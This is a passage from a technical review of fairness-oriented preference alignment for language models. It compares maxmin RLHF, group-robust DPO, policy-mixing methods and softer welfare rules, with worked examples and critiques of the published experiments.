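With a separate model for each group, $d$ replaces the first two terms. With $d=1000$ and $q=3$, those two terms come to about 31,000 for two groups, 630 for a hundred groups and 71 for a thousand. The theory therefore guarantees no benefit from sharing with two groups, but a large one with a thousand. These figures are rough because they leave out unknown constants. In a simulation with 24 groups, 24 features and 3 shared ones, the two terms come to 38, against 24 for separate models, yet sharing did better at every sample size that Zhong and colleagues report.

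The bound also assumes that the groups' weights vary enough to reveal every shared feature. If only one group in a hundred cares about some feature, the other 99 provide almost no information about it, and the assumption fails. Sharing therefore helps a minority that combines common tastes in an unusual way, but not a minority with a taste that no other group has.

Zhong and colleagues use these estimates to bound how far a policy with fixed responses falls short of the best such policy under the average, Nash and egalitarian rules. For the egalitarian rule, the worst-off group's expected reward falls short by at most the error above times a coverage factor, $C^*$, which is large if some group's comparisons contain little information about the best policy's responses. When groups supply different amounts of data, $n$ is the size of the smallest group's sample, so extra data from the majority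 don't improve the guarantee. The analysis also assumes that the developer knows everyone's group and that annotators answer honestly.

Comparing groups also requires a common zero point. Zhong and colleagues set one by convention, giving every group's reward function the same constant. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that assuming linear rewards is enough, but the zero points of the shared features are still arbitrary.

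If a group's preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A), no reward function can represent them, so there are no expected rewards for maxmin to be applied to. For this case, Zhong and colleagues average the groups' preferences and look for a random mixture of responses that no alternative beats on average. Their error bound grows with the number of possible responses, so it is of little use for open-ended text.

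### The cost of finding the worst-off group

Maxmin may also need extra data because the developer has to find out which group is worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that the larger of two amounts of data is enough to find a nearly optimal maxmin policy. The first grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall, just as in ordinary RLHF. The second is for identifying the worst-off group and grows roughly as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between that group and any other. Halving the gap multiplies the second amount by about 16.

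They measure the gap by entropy, using the lemma that fails in general, so the formula is unreliable. The underlying idea also exaggerates the difficulty. Suppose the developer knows every group's expected reward under every policy to within 0.01. The lowest estimate is then within 0.01 of the true lowest reward, even if it belongs to the wrong group, so a policy chosen on these estimates can fall short of the best by at most 0.02. Nearly tied groups are hard to tell apart, but confusing them lowers the minimum reward only slightly. All the groups that shape the maxmin policy are exactly tied under it, so a rule that required a clear gap would need unlimited data in the most common case. Zhong and colleagues' egalitarian bound has no gap term and shrinks at the same rate as their bound for the average rule.

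The policy may exploit errors in the estimated rewards. To guard against this, both research teams use pessimism, which means scoring a policy by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. Pessimism can change which group counts as worst off. If group A's expected reward is 0.50 ± 0.05 and group B's is 0.60 ± 0.30, their pessimistic values are 0.45 and 0.30. B now counts as worst off, although it is probably better off than A. This can happen with Zhong and colleagues' method, which allows a different margin for each group, but not with Mukherjee and colleagues' method, which subtracts the same amount for every group.

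### Deciding whom to ask

If the developer can still collect data, the simplest way to make up for a group's small size is to collect more comparisons from its members. Suppose there is money for 10,000 comparisons and the minority is 5% of the population. Proportional sampling gives the minority 500 comparisons and the majority 9,500. If each group gets 5,000 instead, the error in estimating the minority's preferences falls by about two thirds, while the error for the majority rises by 38%.

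Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply this idea to individuals. In their setting, a language model predicts each person's choices from a written profile, and the developer can afford to replace only some of the predictions with the person's real answers. They define a person's utility, $U_i$, as 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them, counting a real answer as free of error. The developer then selects questions to maximise

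$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+0.5)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

The weights $w_i$ can favour a chosen target group. With $\rho=1$ and equal weights, this is the average rule. Lower values of $\rho$ give more priority to people whose labels are poor, and Ding and colleagues prove that a sufficiently negative $\rho$ selects the maxmin allocation if it is unique.

The method can't measure the error in a prediction before asking the person, so it estimates the error using three other language models. If the first model gives a response a 90% chance of being preferred and the others average 50%, the expected squared error is 0.41. If the others also average 90%, it is 0.09, and asking is less useful. The method repeatedly picks the question with the largest estimated gain in welfare and updates that person's utility. This selection is the best possible if the estimates are right.

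The experiments covered 20% of the comparisons and used mostly synthetic people and answers. The table shows average utility, as a percentage, for one of the collections of simulated people.

| How the questions were selected | Everyone | Worst-served 10% | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real answers | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| By welfare, $\rho=1$, equal weights | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
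| By welfare, $\rho=-5$, double weight for the target group | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Random selection removes about a fifth of the error because it makes a fifth of the labels perfect. Selection by welfare removes nearly half, mostly by finding the predictions that are wrong. Putting the worst-served first contributes little. With equal weights, lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −5 raised the utility of the worst-served 10% by no more than 0.3 percentage points in any of the four main collections. One reason is that $\rho=-5$ is still far from maxmin, since a small improvement for someone at 77% counts only about 26% more than the same improvement for someone at 82%.

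Ding and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on the mixed labels. The welfare-based selection recovered 75 to 86% of the average improvement from a full set of real answers. When 13 people ranked responses by how well they suited a given profile, they gave this policy about the same average rank as the one trained on every real answer (2.30 and 2.31, where 1 is best). But in the two collections where the researchers varied the welfare priorities, doing so changed each measure of the trained policy's performance on the people in the training data by at most 0.13 percentage points.

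A person's utility in this work measures how accurately the training labels represent them. A policy trained on perfect labels for someone can still serve them badly if it has to give everyone the same answers and others want different ones. The policies here avoided that conflict because they received each person's profile. The method could supply better data for maxmin training, but Ding and colleagues didn't test it with a single policy that has to serve everyone. Answers from real people would also be less reliable than the method assumes, since people asked to repeat their judgments after three days often reversed them.

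## Training one policy for the worst-off group

Once a developer has a reward function for each group, they can train the policy. Ordinary RLHF uses one fixed reward, but under maxmin the reward changes whenever a different group becomes worst off.

### The MaxMin-RLHF loop

Chakraborty and colleagues deal with this by repeating four steps:

1. Generate responses with the current policy and score them with every group's reward model.
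2. Average each group's scores to estimate its expected reward.
3. Pick the group with the lowest average.
4. Take one reinforcement learning step that raises that group's reward minus the KL penalty.

Step 4 uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in one update. In a small test with GPT-2, the loop produced film reviews that were both positive and short, whereas pooled training had neglected length. This was an easy case because a single review can satisfy both groups.

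When groups want opposite answers, the loop can swing between them. Suppose each step moves the policy a fraction $\rho$ of the way, in log probabilities, towards the policy $\pi_k$ that the chosen group would pick for itself:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\rho}\,\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\rho}$$

This simplifies what PPO does, but it shows the problem. With $\rho=1$, the developer retrains fully for the worst-off group in each round. In the running example with three responses and $\beta=0.1$, training for the minority produces a policy that answers C 99% of the time. The majority is now worst off, so the next round produces a policy that answers A 95% of the time, which makes the minority worst off again. The policy never settles on B, although the maxmin policy gives B more than half the time.

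Smaller steps reduce the swings. The table shows how the neglected group fares after each kind of step, once the loop has settled into a pattern. Under the maxmin policy, both groups would get 0.56.

| Step size $\rho$ | Minority's reward after a step for the majority | Majority's reward after a step for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

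With $\rho=0.01$, neither group would fall more than about 0.01 below the maxmin value. Small steps work because the policy then reflects many recent steps. After a long run, the policy is close to $\prod_k\pi_k^{\lambda_k}$, where $\lambda_k$ is the share of recent steps that went to group $k$. The maxmin solution has the same form, so the loop finds the right weights through how often it picks each group.

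With a fixed step size, the policy never quite stops swinging between groups, and the final policy favours whichever group the last few steps served. Chakraborty and colleagues keep the last policy, and their main text doesn't prove that the training loop converges. Near the maxmin policy the groups are almost tied, so small sampling errors can decide which one the loop picks. PPO also relies on running predictions of the reward, which are out of date each time the reward function changes.

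A smoother method keeps a weight $\lambda_k$ for every group, trains on the weighted reward $\sum_k\lambda_k r_k$, and adjusts the weights a little each round:

$$\lambda_k\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\lambda_k\,e^{-\eta u_k}}{\sum_j\lambda_j\,e^{-\eta u_j}}$$

Here $u_k$ is the group's current expected reward and $\eta$ is a step size. If two groups start with equal weights and have rewards of 0.45 and 0.55, then with $\eta=1$ the new weights are 0.525 and 0.475. The original loop would put all the weight on the first group for that step. Once the rewards are equal, the weights stay at the values that made the rewards equal. A very large $\eta$ would bring the swings back, because nearly all the weight would move to the group with the lowest reward.

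### Group-robust preference optimisation

Ramesh and colleagues use a weight update of this kind in group-robust preference optimisation, but they apply it to DPO losses, so they don't need reward models. They rewrite the largest group loss as a weighted sum:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\alpha}\sum_k\alpha_k\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_k)$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ can't be negative and add up to 1. This is a game between two players with opposite aims: the weights shift towards groups with high losses, and the policy changes to reduce the weighted loss. Each round has three steps:

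1. Draw one comparison at random from the whole dataset. Call its group $g$ and its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply $\alpha_g$ by $e^{\eta N\ell/N_g}$, where $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ is the number from group $g$. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Change the policy to reduce $\ell$, with a step size proportional to $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for a small group's lower chance of selection in step 1. Ramesh and colleagues leave out the loss's minus sign when they describe the algorithm. This is apparently a mistake, because without the sign a badly served group would lose weight.

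Suppose a majority supplies 80% of the comparisons and a minority 20%, both weights start at 0.5, and $\eta=0.1$. The policy starts as the reference model, so the first comparison has a loss of 0.693 whichever group it comes from. If it comes from the minority, the update multiplies the minority's weight by $e^{0.1\times5\times0.693}=1.41$. After rescaling, the weights are 0.586 for the minority and 0.414 for the majority. The policy's step is then multiplied by $0.586\times5=2.93$.

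Suppose the second comparison comes from the majority, and the policy assigns a 40% chance of winning to the response the annotator chose. The loss is $-\ln0.4=0.916$, so the update multiplies the majority's weight by $e^{0.1\times1.25\times0.916}=1.12$. The weights become 0.558 for the minority and 0.442 for the majority, and the multiplier for the policy's step is $0.442\times1.25=0.55$. The algorithm draws an average of four majority comparisons for every minority one. If all the losses were equal, the four smaller increases would exactly offset the one larger increase, and the groups would end up with equal weights again. A group gains weight in the long run only if its average loss is higher than the other group's.

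### How fast it converges

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the largest group loss approaches its lowest possible value at a rate of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so halving the error bound takes four times as many rounds. The bound also grows with $\sqrt{N/N_{\min}}$, where $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $N_{\min}$ is the number from the smallest group. If that group supplies 1% of the data instead of 50%, the same guarantee takes about 50 times as many rounds. Reweighting gives a small group its full influence but makes training noisier.

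The proof assumes that the loss is bounded, convex in the model's parameters and not too steep, and that the parameters stay within a bounded convex region. These conditions hold if the developer trains only the last layer of the network. They generally fail if the developer trains the whole network, because the loss is then not convex. The guarantee also applies to the parameters averaged over all rounds, whereas the algorithm returns those from the last round. It covers only the loss on the training data, so the model could still overfit to a small group.

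### A policy that knows who is asking

Ramesh and colleagues put the group's label in the prompt, so their policy can answer A to the majority and C to the minority in the running example, which a MaxMin-RLHF policy can't do. The worst-off group under their method is therefore the one whose preferences are hardest to learn, and the groups may not be in conflict over a shared answer.

The main simulation by Ramesh and colleagues has two groups, eight possible actions and 300 comparisons, and the reward is a weighted sum of four features. The features are in a different order for each group, and so are the weights. The two changes cancel, so by their formulas both groups assign exactly the same reward to every action. The groups compete only because the policy has one set of parameters, and parameters that suit one ordering of the features don't suit the other. Over 20 runs, the robust method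 had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary DPO. It also did better than reweighting the data by group size when the groups differed in how hard they were to learn.

In an appendix, Ramesh and colleagues describe a simulation that is closer to maxmin. Both groups have the same features but different reward weights, so the policy can't distinguish the groups and has to choose one action for both. The researchers measured how much reward the worst-served group lost compared with its best action. When the groups' data also differed in difficulty, robust DPO had the smallest loss of any method.

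They repeated the test with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

IPO pushes the difference between the two log ratios towards a fixed target, whereas DPO always rewards a larger difference. The robust version of IPO reduced the worst-group training objective on new data, but the worst-served group lost more reward than under ordinary IPO. Ramesh and colleagues attributed this to overfitting. The result also confirms that lowering the largest loss doesn't necessarily help the worst-off group.

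### The experiment with five countries

Ramesh and colleagues ran a test on real opinions by training Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on multiple-choice survey data from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt named the country and asked for the opinion of people there. The most popular answer in that country was the preferred response, and a randomly chosen alternative was the rejected one. The model therefore learned to predict each country's most common view, and minority views within a country had no influence.

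The researchers compared ordinary IPO with the robust version over five runs. On average, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and the five countries' losses were closer together. The researchers present these results as graphs without exact values. If they held out 10% of each country's questions for testing, as they did for the data as a whole, China's accuracy was measured on about 31 questions and Japan's on about 71, so small differences could be due to chance.

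The algorithm gave more weight to groups 2 and 5, which did worst before preference training began. If the numbers follow the order in which Ramesh and colleagues list the countries, these groups are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data of the five and Egypt has almost as much as Nigeria, so a shortage of data wouldn't explain why they did worst. The researchers conclude that the underlying model was worse at predicting these groups' answers from the start. The method is therefore useful when a model predicts some populations' answers poorly, but this result provides little evidence about how to choose a single answer when populations disagree.

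The weights also depend heavily on the step size. The researchers used $\eta=5\times10^{-7}$, which is small but still has an effect because the IPO losses are large. With their $\beta$ of 0.01, the target in the loss is 50, so every comparison starts with a loss of 2,500. One comparison from China raises that country's weight by about 1%, which is a reasonable pace. With the step size of 0.1 from the DPO example, a single comparison would give China practically all the weight.

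### Combining policies that already exist

Both methods so far train a new policy whenever the groups change. MPO, short for mixing preference optimisation, avoids this by reusing policies that serve one group each. Wang and colleagues first train a policy $\pi_k$ for every group, then look for the weights in the combined policy $\prod_k\pi_k^{\lambda_k}$. The best weights minimise

$$F(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda_k}\right]$$

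In each round, the algorithm samples a prompt and a batch of responses (40 in the experiments) from the reference model. It estimates how $F$ changes with each group's weight, then updates the weights multiplicatively. The slope for group $k$ is the average of $\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the combined policy's responses, so a group loses weight if its own policy already favours those responses. The search changes only the $K$ group weights, so it takes far less compute than reinforcement learning. One step as printed omits the division by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that the formula requires.

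Wang and colleagues present MPO as a solution to the maxmin objective, but their rescaling changes what it optimises. They subtract $\beta\log Z_k(x)$ from group $k$'s rewards, where $Z_k(x)$ is the constant that makes $\pi_k$ sum to 1. After this, the highest value that any policy can give the group, net of the KL penalty, is exactly 0. The group's value under a shared policy $\pi$ is

$$-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_k\big]$$

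This is the negative of the alignment gap from the impossibility theorem. MPO therefore minimises the largest gap, which makes it a regret rule.

In the larger of two experiments, Wang and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and treated helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as the three groups. They compared MPO with MaxMin-RLHF and with Reward Soups, which averages the parameters of separately trained models. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred each policy's responses to the reference model's, excluding ties.

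| Policy | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soups, $\beta=0.1$ | 44.8% | 59.4% | 56.4% | 44.8% |
| MaxMin-RLHF, $\beta=0.1$ | 44.6% | 56.1% | 51.4% | 44.6% |
| MPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 46.3% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 46.3% |
| Reward Soups, $\beta=0.5$ | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF, $\beta=0.5$ | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| MPO, $\beta=0.5$ | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% | 53.1% |

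MPO has the highest minimum at both settings. At $\beta=0.5$, it is the only one of the three policies to beat the reference model on every objective. At $\beta=0.1$, its lead is less than two percentage points, the table has no margins of error, and all three policies are less helpful than the reference model.

The humour result at $\beta=0.1$ is also odd. MPO gave the humorous policy almost no weight, so the combined policy drew mainly on the helpful and harmless ones. Those two had humour win rates of only 39.1% and 46.3%, yet their combination reached 54.1%. The improvement could be real, but the win rates may well be noisy.

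The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF doesn't isolate the effect of the aggregation method either. Wang and colleagues trained MPO's separate policies with DPO on human comparisons, but trained the MaxMin-RLHF policy with PPO using three public reward models. Some of the difference could come from the training data or the reward models.

### Moving towards a target

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, also combine existing policies, but they allow a range of welfare rules. They score a list of expected rewards $u_1,\dots,u_m$ by

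$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^m\alpha_i\,u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},\qquad p\le1$$

where the $\alpha_i$ are importance weights that add up to 1. With $p=1$ this is the average, and as $p$ falls towards $-\infty$ it becomes the minimum. Suppose two equally important rewards are 1 and 0. The average rule scores them 0.5 and maxmin scores them 0, while $p=0.5$ gives 0.25.

The developer chooses a target score $c$, and the algorithm tries to bring the rewards as close as possible to a combination that meets the target. For maxmin, the target is that every reward be at least $c$. In each round, the algorithm estimates the current rewards, finds the nearest point that meets the target, and uses the direction to that point as the new weights. If the target is 0.6 and two groups have rewards of 0.5 and 0.2, they fall short by 0.1 and 0.4, so their weights are 0.2 and 0.8. A group that already has 0.6 gets no weight.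 Each round is then an ordinary problem of maximizing a weighted sum of rewards, which the developer can solve by combining the separate policies.

The method depends on choosing a sensible target $c$. Xiong and Singh prove that if $c$ differs from the best possible minimum by some amount, the worst-off group loses at most $\sqrt{m}+1$ times that amount. In the running example with $\beta$ close to 0, the best possible minimum is 0.583. A target of 0.6 would give the minority 0.581. With a target of 1, which both groups cannot reach at once, the nearest policy answers B about 95% of the time and C about 5%, which gives the minority only 0.527. A target of 0.5 is too low, because always answering B meets it.

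Xiong and Singh also let groups of people put different weights on the same objectives, so one group might care mostly about harmlessness and another about helpfulness. The algorithm can look for rewards that meet every group's target at once, or minimise a combined measure of how far each group is from its target. This requires the groups to agree on which answer is more harmless, and they can differ only in how much harmlessness matters to them.

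The practical version used three policies trained from Llama-2-7B with PPO, one each for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The algorithm ran for seven rounds and estimated the rewards from 100 samples per round. One set of tests used $p=0.5$, which favours balance much less strongly than maxmin, and measured the distance from the target, so lower is better. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the algorithm's distance was 0.015, compared with 0.078 for Reward Soups and 0.103 for MOD, an earlier method that combines policies with fixed weights. The algorithm also had the lowest distance at all four unequal weightings.

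The method's advantage was smaller for harmlessness and humour. It and MOD were within 0.006 of each other at three of the five weightings, and MOD was slightly ahead at one of them. The tests favour the method because it minimises the same distance that Xiong and Singh use to score it, whereas Reward Soups and MOD are designed to optimise a weighted average. A fourth method, which trained directly on the combined reward, usually did far worse, but it had to treat every negative reward as 0 and so could learn nothing from those cases.

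### What each method needs

| Method | What the developer trains | What the developer must run to answer a user |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | A reward model for each group, then one policy by reinforcement learning | One policy |
| Group-robust preference optimisation | One policy, directly on the comparisons | One policy, plus the user's group label |
| MPO | A policy for each group | Every policy with positive weight |
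| Projection method, practical version | A policy and a reward model for each objective | Every policy with positive weight |

Training with MaxMin-RLHF takes a lot of computation because it generates new text in every round and scores it with every reward model. MPO and the projection method shift much of the computing burden from training to use. Three models with 7 billion parameters each need about 42 gigabytes of memory in total at the usual 16-bit precision, compared with 14 for one, and all three have to process every word of an answer. Wang and colleagues list memory as a limitation. LoRA, which they used for training, could reduce memory use by storing each policy as a small set of changes to a shared model, but the extra computation would remain.

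Combining the policies is also approximate in practice. The formula multiplies the probabilities of whole responses, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Multiplying the policies' probabilities for each token is feasible, but it generally gives a somewhat different distribution over whole responses. A developer could train one new model to imitate the combination. That model would take less compute to run, but training it would use up some of the compute saved by combining existing policies.

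The largest models in these experiments have 7 billion parameters, and none of the four papers describes using its method in a deployed product.

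## What maxmin costs on average, and rules that soften it

In the running example, always answering A gives an average reward of 0.80 per person, and the maxmin policy gives 0.58. The maxmin rule therefore lowers the average by 0.22 when the developer knows every group's rewards exactly and finds the best policy. In a real training run, the average can also fall because the minority's reward model is wrong or training ended at a poor policy.

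### Conflict, noise and poor training

In a real conflict, the average loss from maxmin depends on the size of each group, although the maxmin policy itself does not. If the minority in the example were 2% of the population instead of 20%, the same policy would lose 0.40 per person. If it were half the population, the average rule would choose B, and maxmin would lose only 0.02. A developer who averages over groups instead of people would also calculate a loss of 0.02, because each group then counts for half whatever its size.

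A stronger KL penalty also reduces the average performance lost to maxmin, since it keeps both rules' policies near the same reference model. With $\beta=1$, the best policy for the average gets 0.613 per person and the maxmin policy gets 0.535, a difference of about 0.08.

Errors in estimating the minority's rewards can hurt everyone. Suppose the developer estimates the minority's reward for B as 0.2 when it is really 0.5. B then looks like a poor compromise, and with $\beta$ close to 0 the maxmin policy answers A half the time and C half the time. Both groups get 0.50 instead of 0.58. If the developer instead overestimates the reward as 0.7, the policy always answers B. The average rises to 0.66, but the minority still gets 0.50 instead of 0.58. Mukherjee and colleagues found that MaxMin-RLHF does much worse when one group supplies little of the data, which is when such errors are largest.

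Poor training can also raise or lower the average. With $\beta=0.1$ and the half-size steps described earlier, the MaxMin-RLHF loop keeps alternating between the groups. The average per person is 0.73 if the loop stops just after a step for the majority and 0.34 if it stops just after a step for the minority, compared with 0.56 under the true maxmin policy.

A simple check helps separate the rule's own cost from the other two. Suppose a developer trains one policy for the average and another for the worst-off group, keeping both equally close to the reference model. If each is the best policy for its own rule, neither can be better than the other for every group. If one does beat the other for every group, the difference must come from training, the estimated rewards or how the developer measured the results.

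### When maxmin costs nothing

Without a KL penalty, maxmin doesn't lower the average if one response is best for every group. The same is true if the policy with the highest average already gives the worst-off group as much as any policy could. Maxmin can also reach the highest average when the groups' favourites differ. It amounts to maximizing an average with special weights on the groups, so nothing is lost if those weights match the groups' shares of the population. In the running example, that would happen if the minority were 7/12 of the population.

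Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested two ways to predict before training whether developers face a real trade-off. They used pairs of objectives, such as helpfulness and correctness, instead of groups of people. The first predictor is the conflict rate, which is how often the two objectives favour different responses in the training data. The second is the correlation between the two objectives' scores on the reference model's own answers.

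They trained models with a version of DPO that puts an adjustable weight on each objective, and used five different weights for each pair. On HelpSteer, where people had scored the responses, both measurements predicted the results well:

- Helpfulness and correctness conflicted on 3% of pairs and had a correlation of 0.98. Both improved at all five weights.
- Helpfulness and complexity conflicted on 20% of pairs and had a correlation of about 0.1. Both improved at two of the five weights.
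- Helpfulness and brevity conflicted on 77% of pairs. They didn't improve together at any weight in the main tests, and did so at only one weight when training used a shorter length limit, so the developer would usually have to choose between them.

The predictions failed on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored the responses. Helpfulness correlated at 0.81 or higher with honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, but no trained model improved both objectives in any pair. Much of the apparent conflict came from long, repetitive answers, which the scoring model marked down. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same models with a limit on repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. A developer could easily have mistaken the loss from repetition for an effect of serving two objectives. The experiments used one training run per model, so small differences between weights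 may not be reliable.

The conflict rate can also exaggerate a trade-off. Suppose one group wants positive film reviews, another wants short ones, and tone is unrelated to length. The two groups will choose different reviews in about half of all random pairs, but a review that is both short and positive would suit both groups. The conflict rate is calculated from the responses the developer collected, and the trained policy may be able to write better ones.

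### Win rates in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments

The GPT-2 experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues was a case of this kind. MaxMin-RLHF made the film reviews short while keeping them positive, which left the majority no worse off because its simulated members were indifferent to length. An average rule that used the two groups' true rewards would also favour short, positive reviews. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of pooled training, but it provides little evidence about how much fairness lowers average performance when groups disagree.

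The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three datasets called P1, P2 and P3. Each dataset had two groups of simulated users who wanted answers written in different ways. Chakraborty and colleagues trained ordinary RLHF policies on several mixtures of the two groups and compared them with a maxmin policy. GPT-4 judged each policy's answers against those of the original Tulu2-7B, according to each group's preferences.

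The table shows the win rates on P3, where the maxmin policy won 57.78% of comparisons for the majority and 55.56% for the minority. The last two columns are calculated from these win rates, with each group weighted by its size.

| Majority-to-minority ratio | Pooled policy, majority | Pooled policy, minority | Pooled policy, per person | Maxmin policy, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 55.85% | 52.62% | 54.2% | 56.7% |
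| 2:1 | 55.56% | 48.89% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| 6:1 | 58.06% | 46.67% | 56.4% | 57.5% |
| 10:1 | 56.00% | 45.00% | 55.0% | 57.6% |

Chakraborty and colleagues weight the two groups equally in their average, which makes maxmin look better than counting each person equally would. At 10:1, maxmin leads by 6.2 points in their average but by 2.6 points per person. It still leads per person at every ratio, and also on the other datasets, by 3.5 to 5.1 points on P1 and by 0.7 to 3.0 points on P2.

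Some of the maxmin policy's lead in these results must come from better training, better reward models or chance, because maxmin can't improve average performance if both methods work as intended. At 10:1, the pooled policy should be close to the best policy for the majority, yet the maxmin policy had a higher win rate even among the majority on all three datasets.

Chance could account for much of it, because the researchers tested each policy on only 50 prompts, which gives a win rate near 55% a standard error of about 7 points. No per-person lead is larger than that. Using the same prompts for both policies may make the comparison somewhat more precise, but the twelve comparisons are not independent, because they involve only three maxmin policies. The gain for the minority is more convincing, because maxmin did better for that group in all twelve comparisons, by up to 16 points.

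The training data may also have favoured maxmin. Chakraborty and colleagues say they trained the separate reward models on 60 users split equally between the groups, and they report only one maxmin result per dataset. The maxmin policy therefore seems never to have relied on a reward model trained on a few minority users, whereas the pooled policies used increasingly unbalanced data. The 1:1 row is the fairest comparison, where maxmin leads by 1.4 to 4.8 points across the three datasets.

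The groups' preferences were probably also more compatible than they sound. Even in P1, where one group wanted primary-school-level answers and the other wanted PhD-level answers, the maxmin policy beat the original model for both, with win rates of 57.5% and 60%. GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people with these preferences would judge the answers the same way.

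### Evidence that a minimum rule lowers the average

In more recent experiments, by contrast, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) report in *APPA* that training on the lowest group reward lowers overall performance, and they propose a softer rule. They work with federated learning, in which each group keeps its data private. A central server trains the policy with PPO and sends the policy's answers to the groups. Each group returns a reward, and the server combines the rewards into one.

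The policy answers multiple-choice survey questions. In one task it estimates what share of a group would choose each option, and in the other it ranks the options by popularity. The prompt refers to "a typical group" without naming one, so the policy gives the same answer for every group. The groups are countries in one dataset and demographic groups within the United States in the other. Each group's reward measures how closely the policy's answer matches the group's opinions, as predicted by a small model called PluralLLM.

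APPA, which stands for Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment, gives more weight to groups that have done badly so far. If $h_g$ is a running average of group $g$'s past rewards, its weight is

$$\alpha_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(1-h_j)/0.1}}$$

With two groups at 0.5 and 0.8, the group at 0.5 gets about 95% of the weight. The server then combines the $N$ groups' rewards for an answer as $\log\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\big)$. Once the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the server switches to a plain average.

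The table shows the mean score over groups, followed by the score of the worst-served group. Higher is better.

| Task and groups | Model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Shares, countries | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Shares, countries | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
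| Shares, US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| Shares, US groups | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| Ranking, countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Ranking, countries | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Ranking, countries | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
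| Ranking, US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| Ranking, US groups | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| Ranking, US groups | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The minimum rule has a clearly lower mean than the average rule in only three of these eleven cases, all ranking tasks. The largest drop is from 0.526 to 0.451, for Llama ranking answers by country. In seven cases the two means are within 0.006, and in one the minimum rule's mean is higher by 0.084. These figures support the claim that the minimum rule lowers overall performance in some settings, but not that it does so in general.

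APPA usually does best on both measures. Its worst-group score is higher than the minimum rule's in nine of the eleven cases, and its mean is higher than the average rule's in ten. The average rule trains directly on the mean, so it must have fallen short of its own best policy, and some of the differences therefore reflect how well each training run went. The results have no margins of error. In a twelfth case, Qwen estimating shares for US groups, the minimum rule's mean was 0.823 and APPA's was 0.780.

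For the country shares task, the adaptive weights also seem too even to explain the improvement. Before PPO, Gemma's mean score was 0.786 and its worst country's was 0.779, a gap that gives the worst country only about 7% more weight than a country with the mean score. By the end of APPA training, the difference in weight would be about 20%. APPA was therefore training on something close to a plain average, yet it scored higher than the average rule on both the mean and the worst-served country. The weights could matter more for US groups, where the gap was larger and the worst-served group would have started with over three times as much weight as a group at the mean.

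Srewa and colleagues say that APPA improves the worst group's score by up to 28% over the average rule. That figure comes from Gemma ranking answers by country, where APPA scored 0.461 and the average rule scored 0.359. But the original Gemma model already scored 0.434 for its worst country before any of this training, so APPA's gain over that model was about 6%. Supervised fine-tuning had lowered the score to 0.329 before PPO began, and the average rule recovered only part of that loss.

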